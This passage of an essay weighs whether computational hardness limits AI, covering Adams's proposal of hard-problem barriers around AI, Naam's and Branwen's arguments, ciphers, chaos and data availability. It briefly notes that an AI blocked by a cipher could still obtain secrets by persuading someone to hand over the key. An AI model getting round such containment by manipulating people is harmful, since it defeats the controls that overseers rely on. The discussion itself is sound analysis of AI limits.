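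Adams (2026) draws a much broader conclusion from hardness results, arguing in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that computational complexity limits any AI system, however intelligent. Adams, who writes for the venture capital firm Pebblebed, objects that predictions about superintelligence rely on a word with no technical definition. Hardness does have a technical definition, which covers every possible method of solving a problem, including methods that only a superintelligence could devise. He proposes using hard problems to build barriers around AI, as cryptographers use them to build ciphers, and expects naturally occurring hard problems to constrain AI systems even without such barriers.

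The writer Ramez Naam applied a similar argument to AI systems that design their own successors. If the effort needed to design a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could design a mind only √2 times as intelligent as they are, or about 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. If difficulty grows faster than ability, each improvement is smaller than the last.

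Branwen reconstructs the general argument as a chain. Most important tasks are computationally hard, so any agent can solve only small instances of them. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than others, which brings slightly greater rewards and makes little difference in the long run. He accepts that the conclusion follows but considers each premise doubtful or false. (In reply to Naam, he points out that an AI could match its own intelligence simply by copying itself.)

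His main example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. The problem is NP-hard, but people have solved an instance with 85,900 cities exactly, because practical cases are often much easier than the worst case. For another instance, with 1.9 million cities, they found a route within 0.05 per cent of the shortest length, which is close enough for all but a few users.

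Complexity classes ignore constant factors, although better code and specialised hardware can make a program thousands of times faster. People can also sometimes change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor for a robot that navigates badly. Branwen argues that small advantages can have large effects. In 2016, the best chess program was rated 476 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak, which implies an expected score of 94 per cent against him, even though chess is equally complex for both.

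These replies are convincing for most of the tasks that people want AI to do. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and claims that complexity theory says nothing practical about the limits of AI, because its results are mainly about fully general solutions. Cryptography is a counterexample. Most of Branwen's replies fail for a well-designed cipher with a 128-bit key:

- Typical cases are no easier, because users choose keys at random and designers make the cipher hard to break for nearly all of them.
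- Approximation doesn't help, because a key with 127 correct bits still decrypts a message to nonsense.
- A computer that is a million times faster can search keys only 20 bits longer. If the cost grew as n², the same computer could handle problems a thousand times larger.

An attacker can get around a cipher by stealing the key. Branwen discusses how intelligence agencies tap cables, plant backdoors and exploit software bugs, and concludes that the difficulty of factoring is "often among the least of the factors" in a system's security. This is a good reason to expect that a capable AI could obtain many secrets, but not that it could break the cipher.

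Many naturally occurring hard problems, unlike ciphers, allow partial success. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about twenty days. But as Finzi and colleagues note, an observer who can't predict the exact state of a chaotic system may still learn how likely its various states are.

A commenter on *Complexity no bar to AI*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, suggests that complexity is a decent guide to difficulty if you look at average cases and approximate answers. This is a better standard than worst-case hardness, but for most tasks outside cryptography, nobody has proved that kind of hardness.

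Treating a hardness theorem as a general ceiling on AI is a mistake. Van Rooij and colleagues made this mistake about human behaviour, and readers of Adams's proposed barriers could easily make it too. A cipher can stop an AI system from reading a message without the key, but not from persuading someone to hand over the key. Machines could also be much better than people at everything within a limit that applies equally to both.

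### When learnable does not mean available

The opposite error is to treat a proof that a rule is learnable as a guarantee that the necessary data exist. The theorems about learning from traces, for example, don't cover how to obtain the traces.

For some tasks, computers can generate the training data themselves. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned by playing against itself and needed only the rules. But a commenter in the Hacker News thread on *Complexity No Bar to AI* points out that efficient shortcuts to hard problems often need training data, and that physical experiments may be the only source. Faster computers don't much shorten the time it takes to build equipment for such experiments, such as a particle accelerator.

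Suppose a theorem guaranteed that 10,000 examples were enough to learn which patients a drug would protect from dementia, and each example required following one patient for ten years. The computation might take an afternoon, but the first complete dataset would be at least ten years away. Data from another task might shorten the wait, but it might not. Finzi and colleagues stress that their measure of learnable structure shows how much a model can extract from a dataset, not whether what it extracts will be useful for a particular new task. Forecasting such a capability requires estimating how many relevant examples people will collect, and by when.
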